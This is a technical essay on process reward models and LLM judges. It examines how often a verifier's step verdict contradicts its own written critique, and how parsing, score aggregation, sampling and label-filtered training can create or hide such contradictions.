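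Interference also need not produce a contradiction. The earlier rejection might lead the verifier to imagine a flaw in step 3, so that its critique and label agree but are both wrong. Or it might write a critique that identifies no flaw in the step and then reject the step anyway, which would be a rejecting contradiction. Khalifa and colleagues do not distinguish between these outcomes.

### The missing rejecting contradiction

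Khalifa and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues print no chains with a clear rejecting contradiction, meaning one that an earlier error can't explain. Rahman and colleagues evidently expect some verifiers to contradict themselves, because their prompt for reviewing a verification lists "inconsistent final verdict" as a fault. But they define it as a mismatch between the step-by-step analysis and the overall conclusion, so it concerns the verdict on the whole solution rather than on a single step.

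The closest example comes from verifiers that judge whole answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models explain their judgment of an answer and then mark the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the color that Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3.

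GPT-4o, as the verifier, rejected this answer from the solver. In its explanation, GPT-4o agreed that two of the six possible outcomes were favorable, which gives a probability of 1/3. It then claimed that the probability should be 1/5 because Bob must return one specific ball out of the six, but that reasoning would give 1/6.

GPT-4o accepted facts that imply the answer, 1/3, is right, but then stated that 1/3 was wrong, and its verdict agrees with that statement. The contradiction is between the counting and the conclusion within the explanation, not between the explanation and the verdict. Someone who gave more weight to the counting might call this a rejecting contradiction, but it would still not come from a step verifier.

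Another rejection in Zhou and colleagues' paper only appears to contradict its critique. The solver had to decide whether a few statements, including that platypuses are mammals without teeth, imply that platypuses are reptiles. It answered "Uncertain", which is the benchmark's official answer. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, described the solver's reasoning as mostly correct but argued that the answer should have been "No". The rejection is consistent with that critique, which faults the final answer.

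Zhou and colleagues suggest that in both cases the verifier worked out its own answer and rejected the solver's because the two didn't match. A step verifier could reject a sound step for the same reason, without finding a flaw in it. If it wrote down its own result and the mismatch, the critique would contain a reason for the label, although a bad one. Otherwise, the output would look like a rejecting contradiction.

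Zhou and colleagues also print two verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B on different solutions to the same problem, which is to find the probability that two numbers chosen from the first six primes have an even sum. When it rejected a solution by Llama-3.1-8B, it correctly counted the case in which both numbers are 2 and got 13/18. It accepted a solution by GPT-4o that left this case out, agreeing that both numbers must be odd. Each verdict follows from its own critique, but the critiques contradict each other, so a check within a single chain would not detect the contradiction.

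## How often does the verdict contradict the critique?

Nobody has published a contradiction rate for ThinkPRM or GenPRM. Khalifa and colleagues don't report one, and neither do Zhao and colleagues in the April 2025 version of their paper. There appears to be no published rate for any other verifier that labels single steps. The only direct counts are for judges of whole answers, and they depend heavily on who reads the critiques.

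### Counts from judges of whole answers

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) is a multilingual benchmark for judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Each judge wrote a verdict and a rationale, which is equivalent to a critique. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then identified the verdict each rationale implied. The benchmark's "self-consistency" score is the rate at which the implied verdict matched the judge's own, with equal weight for each class of verdict. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest score, 86.9%, and Claude-Sonnet-4 scored 70.9%.

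Subtracting these scores from 100 would give contradiction rates of 13.1% and 29.1%, but that would be a mistake. A rationale too vague to imply any verdict also lowers the score, and so does a rationale that the NLI model misreads. The benchmark's team also asked human annotators which verdict the rationales implied, in cases where the judge's verdict was wrong. The last row is what remains after the other two:

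| What the rationale implied | According to annotators | According to the NLI model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own, wrong verdict | 87% | 70% |
| The correct verdict, so it contradicted the judge | 2% | 14% |
| Anything else | 11%, mostly "can't tell" | 16% |

The annotators found a contradiction in 2% of these rationales, and the NLI model flagged 14%. If the annotators were right, the NLI model wrongly flagged 12% to 14% of the rationales that had no contradiction. In every 100 rationales, that is 12 of the 98 without a contradiction if it caught both real ones, or 14 of the 98 if it caught neither. The paper does not include this calculation. Errors at that rate could account for most of Gemini-2.5-Pro's apparent inconsistency, although the check covered only wrong verdicts and the error rate may be different for right ones.

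The gap between Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro is also hard to interpret. Claude-Sonnet-4's self-consistency was 16 points lower, but its rationales covered more of the reasons people gave than any other judge's. A rationale that mentions more points for and against an answer may be harder for an NLI model to reduce to one verdict.

The rate also depends on how a study treats vague explanations. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a model to audit judges that decide whether an answer meets each rubric item. The model is told to mark a verdict as inconsistent if the explanation contradicts it, fails to justify it or is too vague to support it. Under that rule, most of the "can't tell" cases in the table would count as inconsistent, and the annotators' rate would rise from 2% to nearly 13%.

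The same audit counts a favorable verdict as consistent only if the explanation supports every required part of the item. Suppose a step contains two calculations, and a step verifier accepts the step after its critique checks only one and finds it right. The audit's rule would mark this as inconsistent, but it isn't an accepting contradiction because the critique never states a flaw.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses categories closer to the ones needed here. Language models answer "yes" or "no" to whether a program meets its requirements and explain their answers. GPT-4o then labels each verdict and its explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, under instructions not to judge the program itself. It also records the direction of any contradiction. Answering "yes" while faulting the program in the explanation corresponds to an accepting contradiction, and answering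 "no" while approving it corresponds to a rejecting one.

Data for more such counts already exist. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge answers to 4,444 problems, writing an explanation before each verdict. For each problem, every model judged eight answers from each of the 15 models, or about 8 million explained verdicts in total if they ran every combination. They measured whether the verdicts were right, but not whether the explanations agreed with them.

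### Figures for step verifiers that are not contradiction rates

Several published figures for step verifiers resemble contradiction rates but measure something else. Khalifa and colleagues' counts of invalid judgments are the most detailed. Before fine-tuning, the models often answered in the wrong format, solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, repeated themselves or ran out of tokens. The table shows the share of invalid judgments before and after fine-tuning on 1,000 verification chains. Each of the two ProcessBench subsets has 1,000 solutions.

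| Base model | OlympiadBench: before | After | Omni-MATH: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.4% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.2% | 1.1% | 20.9% | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13.3% | 2.3% | 18.6% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 7.9% | 15.1% | 10.9% | 7.9% |

QwQ-32B-Preview is the exception, since its share almost doubled on OlympiadBench but fell on Omni-MATH. Khalifa and colleagues call the overall change a slight increase, which fits the average of the two subsets (9.4% before and 11.5% after). But their comparison of prompts lists the "before" share on Omni-MATH as 3.2% instead of 10.9%, for what appears to be the same test because the F1 score is identical. If 3.2% is correct, the share rose on both subsets.

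They suspect the cause is LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and they expect training the whole model to solve the problem. But LoRA can't be the full explanation, because they also used it for the 14-billion-parameter model, where invalid judgments almost disappeared.

Invalid judgments are not contradictions, but they affect comparisons of contradiction rates because a study can only count chains that reach a verdict. Those chains are likely to be the easier cases. Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model's accurate chains were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones were 7,000 or 8,000 tokens long.

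Suppose the smallest model's 486 valid chains on OlympiadBench included 10 contradictions before fine-tuning, a rate of 2.1%. After fine-tuning, 986 chains are valid. If the original 486 still include 10 contradictions and the 500 new ones include 15, the rate rises to 2.5% even though no chain got worse. A fair comparison would use only the problems on which both versions gave a verdict, and report the invalid share separately.

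Zhou and colleagues instead count each invalid output as half an acceptance and half a rejection. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but in a count of contradictions it would add half a contradiction for every invalid output, whatever the critique concluded.

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) report a "significant inconsistency" between step-level and outcome-level evaluation. Their benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. For most of it, GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to include particular kinds of error, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition. The main score combines a verifier's F1 on correct steps with its F1 on wrong ones. They compared this score for seven verifiers with how well each chose the best of eight answers.

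The two rankings of the verifiers were almost unrelated, with a Somers' D (a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1) of −0.05. Seven verifiers form 21 pairs, so D would be −0.05 if the rankings put 10 pairs in the same order and 11 in the opposite order. Math-Shepherd-7B scored 47.0 on the benchmark, below the 50.0 of random guessing, yet it was slightly better at choosing answers than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 65.5.

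This inconsistency is between two rankings of models, and none of the seven verifiers writes a critique that its verdict could contradict. The inconsistency is also weak evidence for a lasting mismatch between the two abilities, because the verifiers' accuracies in choosing answers were all between 72.7% and 75.1%, close enough that small random differences could reorder them.

The closest of these figures to a contradiction rate concerns verdicts on steps and on whole answers. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, had the same reasoning models judge answers in two ways. In one, the model examined each step separately and gave a verdict on it. In the other, it examined the whole answer and gave one verdict. They then compared both kinds of verdict with whether the final answer was right. Their figures give these shares of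 answers accepted, counting an answer as accepted step by step only if the model approved every step:

| Model size | Accepted step by step | Accepted as a whole | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 40.8% | 63.3% | 22.5 points |
| 32 billion parameters | 48.3% | 64.3% | 16.0 points |

So the smaller model must have reached opposite verdicts on at least 22.5% of the answers, and the larger one on at least about 16%. The true figures could be higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these totals.

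These figures compare verdicts from separate runs with separate critiques, so they are not contradiction rates. The two verdicts also cover different things, because Kim and colleagues treat the whole-answer verdict as a judgment of the final answer, not of the steps. Still, the figures show that one model's step verdicts and whole-answer verdicts can differ often. A study that compared a step critique with a whole-answer verdict would probably count many such differences as contradictions.

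### Measuring contradictions by masked reading

In masked reading, someone judges what a critique concludes without seeing the verdict. The reader can be a person or a language model. Applied to a step verifier, the procedure would be:

1. Collect verification chains from one verifier with a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings. Set invalid judgments aside and report their share.
2. Separate each critique from its step label and remove any other text that reveals the label.
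3. Shuffle the critiques and give them to the reader one at a time.
4. Have the reader classify the critique's final conclusion as "flaw", "no flaw" or "unclear", without judging whether the step is correct.
5. Restore the labels and count each combination.

Hiding the verdict matters because knowing it can change how someone reads a doubtful critique. A reader who knows that the verifier accepted the step may treat a serious objection as a minor reservation. A reader looking for contradictions may do the opposite and treat a minor reservation as a serious objection. Both the audit for rubric judges and the GPT-4o check on code reviewers show the reader the verdict. In the code-review check, GPT-4o also supplies a short passage of evidence and a confidence score so that a person can review its decisions, a feature worth copying.

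Removing the label from a ThinkPRM chain means deleting the boxed word but keeping sentences such as "This seems right", which belong to the critique. For GenPRM, the reader needs both the analysis and the verification block. The critiques need to be shuffled because some prompts include an instruction to stop after the first wrong step. In those chains, any critique followed by another must have ended in acceptance.

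Steps after the first error need a separate count, since verifiers follow different rules for them.

Sampling settings matter because a verifier's verdict on the same step can change between runs. Kim and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model check each step repeatedly and took the majority verdict, which raised the model's ProcessBench F1 from 64.8 to 73.7. They call this method "self-consistency", but the score of the same name in *PRIMEAPE* compares a verdict with its own rationale.

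The last step should produce two rates, each with its own denominator:

accepting rate = accepted steps with a "flaw" critique / all steps with a "flaw" critique

rejecting rate = rejected steps with a "no flaw" critique / all steps with a "no flaw" critique

A single rate over all steps would hide most accepting contradictions because flawed steps are rare. In the data that Khalifa and colleagues used to train ThinkPRM, only 625 of 8,099 step labels (7.7%) were "incorrect". If a verifier always writes "correct" and 7.7% of its critiques state a flaw, its overall contradiction rate is only 7.7%, but its accepting rate is 100%.

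Unclear critiques belong in neither rate. A study should report how many there are and how often the verifier accepts a step after an unclear critique. In the annotators' readings for *PRIMEAPE*, unclear critiques were several times as common as contradictions.

### What the reader's mistakes do to the count

Even a careful reader will misclassify some critiques, and when contradictions are rare, these mistakes can outnumber them. Let *p* be the true share of critiques that contradict their label and *e* the share that the reader gets wrong. Assume for simplicity that the reader never answers "unclear". A misreading turns agreement into an apparent contradiction and a contradiction into apparent agreement, so

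observed rate = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

With a true rate of 2% and a reader who is wrong 3% of the time, the observed rate is 0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9%. Six in ten of the apparent contradictions are the reader's mistakes. Solving for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (observed rate − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

The correction is accurate only if *e* is known precisely. With an observed rate of 4.88% and an *e* of 3%, it gives the true rate of 2%. Wrongly using an *e* of 2% would give 3.0%, and using 4% would give 1.0%. Researchers can measure *e* by having the reader classify a set of critiques whose conclusions several people have already agreed on. The set needs to include hedged critiques in their natural proportion, or the estimate of *e* will be too low.

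The problem is worse for the accepting rate, which has the small denominator. Take 1,000 steps and a verifier that never contradicts itself. It writes 77 critiques that state a flaw and rejects those steps, and it writes 923 that find none and accepts those. A reader who gets 3% of each kind wrong will record approximately this:

| | Reader finds a flaw | Reader finds no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier rejected the step** | 75 | 2 |
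| **Verifier accepted the step** | 28 | 895 |

The accepting rate appears to be 28 out of 103, or 27%, even though the true rate is zero. The rejecting rate is hardly affected, at 2 out of 897, or 0.2%. At the 12% error rate estimated above for the NLI model, the reader would misread the critiques of 111 accepted steps as stating a flaw, which is more than the number of critiques that actually state one.

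The problem cell holds only 28 critiques, few enough for people to check. If a second reader, also wrong 3% of the time, rereads them, only about one mistake should survive, and the apparent accepting rate should fall to around 1%. The 28 should be mixed with other critiques so that the second reader doesn't know which are suspect. This estimate assumes that the two readers' mistakes are unrelated, but an ambiguous critique may mislead both, so they should discuss the remaining cases or label them "unclear".

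### How many critiques a study needs

Finding no contradictions in a small sample doesn't show that they are rare. If the true rate is *p* and the critiques are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* critiques is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n* on the rate.

| Rate to rule out | Critiques needed if none is a contradiction |
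|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one of the critiques turns out to be a contradiction, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 473 critiques instead of 299.

For the accepting rate, these numbers refer to critiques that state a flaw. If 7.7% of critiques do, a study needs about 3,900 steps, roughly half the number in ThinkPRM's training data, to obtain 299 of them. It could read fewer by sampling mainly from steps that human experts have marked as wrong. But that sample would include too few critiques that wrongly report a flaw in a sound step, which the verifier may be more likely to overrule. The study would have to sample sound steps too and weight the two groups by how common they are.

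The steps should also come from different solutions where possible. Steps in the same solution are not independent because of step label interference, so 299 critiques from 40 solutions give less information about the verifier than 299 from 299 solutions.

Estimating a rate or comparing verifiers takes more data than ruling out a high rate. If the true accepting rate is 2%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 750 critiques that state a flaw. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a verifier with a 2% rate from one with a 4% rate, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,140 such critiques per verifier, or nearly 15,000 steps each if it doesn't oversample flawed steps. All of these figures assume that the readers have already removed their own mistakes from the count.

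## Can reading out the verdict create the contradiction?

Reading out the verdict can, in principle, create the contradiction. A verifier produces text and word probabilities, and a program turns them into a recorded verdict. If the program misreads the text, or follows a rule that departs from it, a consistent chain can be recorded with a verdict that its critique doesn't support. Anyone who counts contradictions from those records will then blame the verifier for something the program did. The examples below are invented except where they name a source.

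### Parsing faults

When the verdict is a written word or number, the program finds it with fixed search rules. None of the texts in this table contradicts itself, but each recorded verdict conflicts with the critique:

| Fault | What the verifier writes | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first label | It labels step 2 "incorrect", finds a slip in its own check and relabels the step "correct" | Step 2 is wrong |
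| Finding "correct" inside "incorrect" | "17 × 6 is 102, so the step is incorrect" | The step is right |
| Swapping the meaning of "yes" | "Does the step contain an error? Yes" | The step is right |
| Miscounting steps | It finds an error in the second step and returns 2 | The third step is wrong |
| Filling in a missing verdict | It states a flaw in step 3 and then runs out of tokens | The solution has no error |

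Taking the last label instead of the first handles a simple revision, but the program also has to know which step each label belongs to. Suppose it matches labels to steps by order, and the verifier labels step 1 "correct", step 2 "incorrect", step 2 again "correct" and step 3 "incorrect". The program assigns the first three labels to the three steps. This one revision therefore creates two contradictions, because the program rejects step 2, which the verifier finally approved, and accepts step 3, in which the verifier found a flaw.

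This matters most when a program prompts the verifier to check its work again, as Khalifa and colleagues do with ThinkPRM, because a second pass can relabel every step. When extracting step labels for ThinkPRM's training data, they discarded chains with missing or malformed labels, but they don't state which label they used if a chain labeled the same step twice.

Searching for whole words prevents a match inside "incorrect", but it doesn't help with negation. In the quadrilateral example, QwQ-32B-Preview writes that "the solution is not correct" just before its boxed "no". A program that searched the whole text for "correct" would record an acceptance, so the search has to be limited to the box. GenPRM's labels, "Yes" and "No", avoid the overlap between "correct" and "incorrect", but a search for "no" that also matches parts of words would find it in "know" and "another".

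Accuracy can hide this kind of fault because few steps are wrong. A program that read every label in ThinkPRM's training data as "correct" would still get 92.3% of them right.

"Yes" means different things in different verifiers. In GenPRM, it accepts the step. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) gives "Does this step contain an error?" as an example of the question for its verifier, so "yes" rejects the step. A program written for one convention would reverse every verdict if it were used with the other. This fault is easy to notice because an accurate verifier would appear to be wrong almost all the time.

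Step numbering is a subtler problem because developers number steps differently, even within one project. The prompt that Khalifa and colleagues used to generate training chains counts from step 1, while their prompt for judging solutions counts from step 0. ProcessBench also counts from 0, as does the prompt in EvalScope's *process bench*, a page documenting a separate tool for running the benchmark. A model can misnumber steps if the solution contains its own headings. For example, if the first paragraph begins with "Step 1", the model may call it step 1 although its index is 0.

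If a verifier returns an index that is one too high, the program accepts the step where the critique found the error and rejects the next step, which the critique may have approved or never examined, so the verdict appears to contradict the critique twice. ProcessBench would count the answer as wrong, so a verifier that located every error correctly but always returned an index one too high would have an F1 of 0.

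ProcessBench uses −1 to mean that the solution has no error, and the prompt in EvalScope explains that −1 "typically denotes 'not found'". Some programming tools, including Python's basic text search, also return −1 when they find no match. If a program searches for a boxed answer, finds none and passes on the −1, it records a missing verdict as a judgment that the solution has no error, when it should record an invalid judgment.

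A missing verdict may be caused by a bug in the program that reads it out. The usual LaTeX command for drawing a box, `\boxed`, begins with `\b`, which means a backspace in an ordinary Python string. A search pattern written that way never finds the box, so the program reports no verdict even if the verifier wrote one every time.

### Forced verdicts

ThinkPRM's program asks the verifier a fixed question at the end of every chain, even if the verifier reached the token limit in the middle of a critique, so the score doesn't depend on finding a boxed verdict.

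The score therefore always exists, even for a chain that would count as an invalid judgment on ProcessBench. During selection or search, that score would look the same as one based on a complete critique.

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the verifier runs out of tokens while examining step 6. It has approved the first five, and the forced answer is "yes". That answer covers steps 7 to 10, which the verifier never discussed. It doesn't contradict the critique, because the critique states no flaw. But if the verifier had just described an error in step 6 and not yet labeled the step, the "yes" would conflict with the last thing it wrote.

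The continued-fraction chain, which has no verdict, shows why such cases are hard to classify. A forced "yes" at the end would contradict the model's finding of an error in step 6, while a forced "no" would not reflect its later doubts. In a masked reading, most readers would probably classify the critique as unclear.

Cut-offs should be uncommon in ThinkPRM. Its training chains averaged 1,037 tokens, and the longest had 3,669. After fine-tuning, the verifier mostly wrote between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, well below the limit. The models it was built from are more likely to be cut off, since many of their inaccurate chains ran close to the limit.

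A forced question can also test something different from the step labels before it. In guided beam search, the solution is usually unfinished. A verifier that has approved every step so far might answer "no" because the solution doesn't yet reach an answer, and this would look like a rejecting contradiction. Khalifa and colleagues included partial solutions in ThinkPRM's training data, which should teach it to judge only the steps written so far. A general-purpose model hasn't had this training.

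Asking the verifier to keep thinking can also make it less accurate. On 200 solutions from the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, the model without fine-tuning became less accurate after about 16,000 tokens of repeated checking, while ThinkPRM made better use of the extra text. The later rounds may have led the model without fine-tuning to abandon correct verdicts, but the results don't show whether its new verdicts agreed with its new critiques.

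### What the score hides

ThinkPRM's score uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same score, 0.75, as probabilities of 0.72 and 0.24. In the second case the model would almost certainly answer "yes" or "no", but in the first it had a 96% chance of writing something else, such as "Wait", "The" or the start of another critique. A program that keeps only the score can't distinguish the two cases, but one that also records the sum of the probabilities, 0.04 or 0.96, could set the first case aside.

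GenPRM's undivided reward errs in the opposite direction. For the first pair, the reward is 0.03, which looks like a firm rejection even though "Yes" is three times as likely as "No".

Capital letters can cause the same trouble. Language models usually treat "yes" and "Yes" as different tokens. The formula that Khalifa and colleagues give uses lowercase words, but their printed training example ends with "Yes". This may be only a matter of notation, and a program can easily add up the different spellings. Suppose one doesn't, and the probabilities after a critique that found a flaw are:

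| Word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.20 |
| "No" | 0.76 |
| "yes" | 0.03 |
| "no" | 0.01 |

The lowercase words alone give a score of 0.75, which accepts the solution. Both spellings together give 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.77) = 0.23, which rejects it. The verifier's verdict matched its critique, and the contradiction came only from the choice of tokens.

In practice, scores cluster near 0 or 1, so values in the middle seem to be unusual. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the clustering to overconfidence, a known problem in language models, and to the use of words like "yes" and "no", whose probabilities tend to be very high or very low. Clustering makes it harder to rank solutions, but it helps the score and the written verdict agree.

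Suppose the program samples the written label at random instead of choosing the more probable word. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature *T*, the odds of "yes" against "no" change from *o* to *o*^(1/*T*), so a temperature below 1 makes the more probable word even more likely. The table shows how often the written label would be "no" even though the score favors "yes". Khalifa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 when they sampled several ThinkPRM chains.

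| Score | "No" at temperature 1 | "No" at temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.7% |

When scores are above 0.95, the label and the score will almost always agree at a threshold of 0.5. If many confident scores disagree with their labels, an error in the program is therefore a more likely cause than random sampling.

Disagreement is easier when a verdict has more than two levels. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of complete attempts by AI agents at command-line tasks. The prompt asked for an analysis of both attempts and then a score for each from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct), with 10 as borderline. The researchers calculated each final score by multiplying every level by its probability and adding the results, instead of using the written score.

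Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for a score of 20, 0.35 for 3 and 0.25 for 2. A judge that writes the most probable score, 20, declares the attempt correct, but the calculated score is 20 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.25 = 9.55, slightly below borderline. This can't happen with two levels, because the normalized score is above 0.5 exactly when "yes" is more probable than "no". A verifier that writes the more probable of the two will therefore always agree with its normalized score.

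The calculated scores were more useful than the written ones. Written scores tied in 27% of comparisons, and the verifier's accuracy at preferring the successful attempt rose from 73.1% with one score token in the calculation to 77.5% with 20. Kwok and colleagues measured accuracy on whole attempts, so the gain doesn't show which kind of score agrees better with the analysis written before it.

### When an average overrules most of its chains

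An average can accept a step that most of the chains reject, as in the earlier example of three GenPRM chains. Now suppose eight chains judge one step, and the score is 0.40 in five of them and 0.95 in the other three. Assume that each chain writes its more probable verdict and that its critique agrees. The five chains each describe a flaw, and the average still accepts the step:

(5 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.95) / 8 = 0.61

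If the program saves the average with one critique chosen at random, there is a 62.5% chance that the saved record will show an accepting contradiction, even though none of the eight chains contains one.

Khalifa and colleagues generated single chains with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, but randomly sampled the chains whose scores they averaged. If a developer generates one greedy chain to explain an averaged score, that chain isn't among those that determined the score.

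Other ways of combining the same eight chains lead to the opposite result:

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 0.61 | Accept |
| Count the written verdicts | 3 accept, 5 reject | Reject |
| Add up each chain's probability for the verdict it wrote | 2.85 accept, 3.00 reject | Reject |

The last rule comes from Ye and colleagues, who use it to measure uncertainty, not to choose the verdict. They sampled ten critiques of each step at temperature 1, normalized the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after each critique, and added up the probabilities for each verdict. Uncertainty is low when nearly all of the total goes to one verdict and highest when the total splits evenly, as it almost does in the example. They also describe a simpler version that only counts the verdicts.

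They tested this with Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct on 1,152 steps from solutions to 150 competition problems. The measure identified wrong verdicts moderately well. When one right and one wrong verdict were paired at random, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A step on which the chains disagree is therefore more likely to have a wrong verdict, which an average alone doesn't show.

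Ye and colleagues took the verdict from a separate chain sampled at a low temperature of 0.1. Printing that verdict next to a critique from one of the ten other chains could also create a contradiction that neither chain contains.

The average can differ from the majority verdict only if the outvoted chains are much more confident. If five of eight chains reject a step, their scores must average at least 0.20 for the average of all eight to reach 0.5, even if the other three give the step a perfect 1, because (5 × 0.20 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 0.5. If seven reject it, their scores must average at least 0.43. Scores that cluster near 0 and 1 rarely meet these conditions. For example, five chains at 0.02 and three at 0.98 average 0.38, which agrees with the majority.

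Clustering still leaves a problem when only one critique is displayed. In that last case the program correctly records a rejection, but three of the eight critiques find no flaw. A reader who sees one of those three will count a rejecting contradiction.

### Three ways of asking for the verdict

The form in which the verifier has to give its verdict also affects the result. The three prompts that Khalifa and colleagues compared show this for two reasoning models without fine-tuning. These are the F1 scores on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench:

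| Model and problems | Single yes or no | Position of first error | Label for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, OlympiadBench | 72.8 | 77.7 | 73.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Omni-MATH | 67.8 | 76.6 | 71.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, OlympiadBench | 50.6 | 65.4 | 40.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, Omni-MATH | 55.5 | 69.0 | 36.6 |

Asking for the position of the first error worked best in all four rows. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the best and worst prompts differed by 5 to 9 points. That is only somewhat more than the 3 to 4 points that changing a few words in the instruction could make in other tests. For QwQ-32B-Preview, the best and worst prompts differed by 25 and 32 points, and the model scored barely above the random baselines of 39.1 and 32.7 when it had to label every step.

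Missing verdicts alone don't explain these differences. For QwQ-32B-Preview, the prompt with the highest F1 also had by far the largest share of invalid judgments, 18.3% on OlympiadBench.

The comparison can't establish that QwQ-32B-Preview often recognized errors but failed to put them into its step labels, because the model wrote new critiques for each prompt. Being asked to locate an error may have made it examine the solution more carefully, which would have improved its critiques along with its verdicts. The scores would look the same if its critiques had stayed equally good and only its labels had become more faithful to them.

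Requiring many labels can also lower the score without any contradiction. Khalifa and colleagues don't explain how they turned step labels into an overall verdict, but the natural rule is to reject a solution if any step is labeled incorrect. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will pass a flawless ten-step solution only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even if every label follows from its critique. A verifier that gives only one overall verdict can dismiss a minor doubt about step 4 after seeing that the rest of the solution is coherent.

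The prompt that asks for the position of the first error also asks for a "yes" or "no" on the solution, so the verifier's two answers can also conflict with each other. For example, the verifier could name step 3 as the first error and then answer "yes", meaning that the solution is correct. Someone who read only the "yes" as the verdict would find an accepting contradiction, but someone who read only the index would not. The published F1 scores don't show how often the two answers conflicted.

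A cleaner test would use one finished set of critiques, without labels, and ask for the verdict on each in all three forms. Because the critiques would be the same, any difference between the verdicts would come from the way of asking. Masked reading could then show which form agreed best with the critiques.

The weak result for step labels is relevant to ThinkPRM because Khalifa and colleagues used the same model and prompt to write its training chains. They kept only the chains in which every step label matched the human annotators' label.

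## Can training create the contradiction?

Training can teach a verifier to contradict itself if the verification chains it learns from contain contradictions, or if it is rewarded for its verdict regardless of the critique. ThinkPRM (Khalifa et al.) and GenPRM (Zhao et al.) are exposed to the first risk because both learned from chains written by another model. Both teams kept a chain only if its verdicts matched reference labels, which is called label filtering, and neither describes checking that the critiques supported the verdicts. The experiments below measure how accurate the resulting verdicts were, not how often they contradicted the critiques.

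### How ThinkPRM's chains were selected

QwQ-32B-Preview wrote ThinkPRM's training chains. The chains check solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled each step of model-written answers to MATH problems. Khalifa and colleagues sampled four chains per solution with little randomness (temperature 0.1) until they had 1,000 acceptable ones. Each had to be at most 4,096 tokens long, with readable labels that all matched the human ones. The team also kept a rough balance between solutions with right and wrong final answers.

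The critiques played no part in the selection. Khalifa and colleagues present this as an advantage because nobody has to write reference critiques, but they concede in a footnote that "Spurious chains may still exist."

ThinkPRM's training data also left out everything after the last label in each chain. If an objection followed the approval of the last step, this cut would remove the objection and, with it, the contradiction. Objections earlier in the chain stayed. In the surface-area example, ThinkPRM still wrote a doubt after its last label, so it didn't learn to stop there every time.

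The training chains end with "Is the solution correct?" and an answer. When Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the procedure in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, they set that answer to "Yes" if every step label was "correct" and "No" otherwise. They attribute this rule to Khalifa and colleagues. If that attribution is right, ThinkPRM's training data contains no conflict between step labels and solution verdicts, although the trained verifier can still break the rule.

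Khalifa and colleagues count 514 of the 1,000 solutions as incorrect but 625 step labels as "incorrect", which leaves some doubt. Their prompt told the model to stop at the first wrong step, so a chain should contain at most one such label. If the model obeyed, at least 111 chains reject a step in a solution counted as correct, presumably because its final answer was right. Under the rule, those chains end in "No". If the verdict instead came from the correctness label used in the solution count, they reject a step and then approve the solution. A more innocent explanation is that some chains continued past the first error and contain several "incorrect" labels.

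### What the filter leaves behind

An invented example shows what label filtering does to contradictions between critiques and step labels. Suppose that 80% of critiques reach the right conclusion about their step and that the label departs from the critique 5% of the time, whether or not the critique is right. The filter keeps the steps with a right label:

| Critique | Label | Share of steps | Result |
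|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows the critique | 76% | Kept |
| Right | Departs from it | 4% | Discarded |
| Wrong | Follows the critique | 19% | Discarded |
| Wrong | Departs from it | 1% | Kept |

The filter reduces contradictions from 5% of steps to 0.01 / 0.77, or 1.3%. It removes every contradiction in which the critique is right and the label is wrong. The rest pair a wrong critique with a right label, because a wrong critique can pass the filter only if the label contradicts it. If steps are independent, the chance that a surviving eight-step chain contains at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.987⁸, or about 10%.

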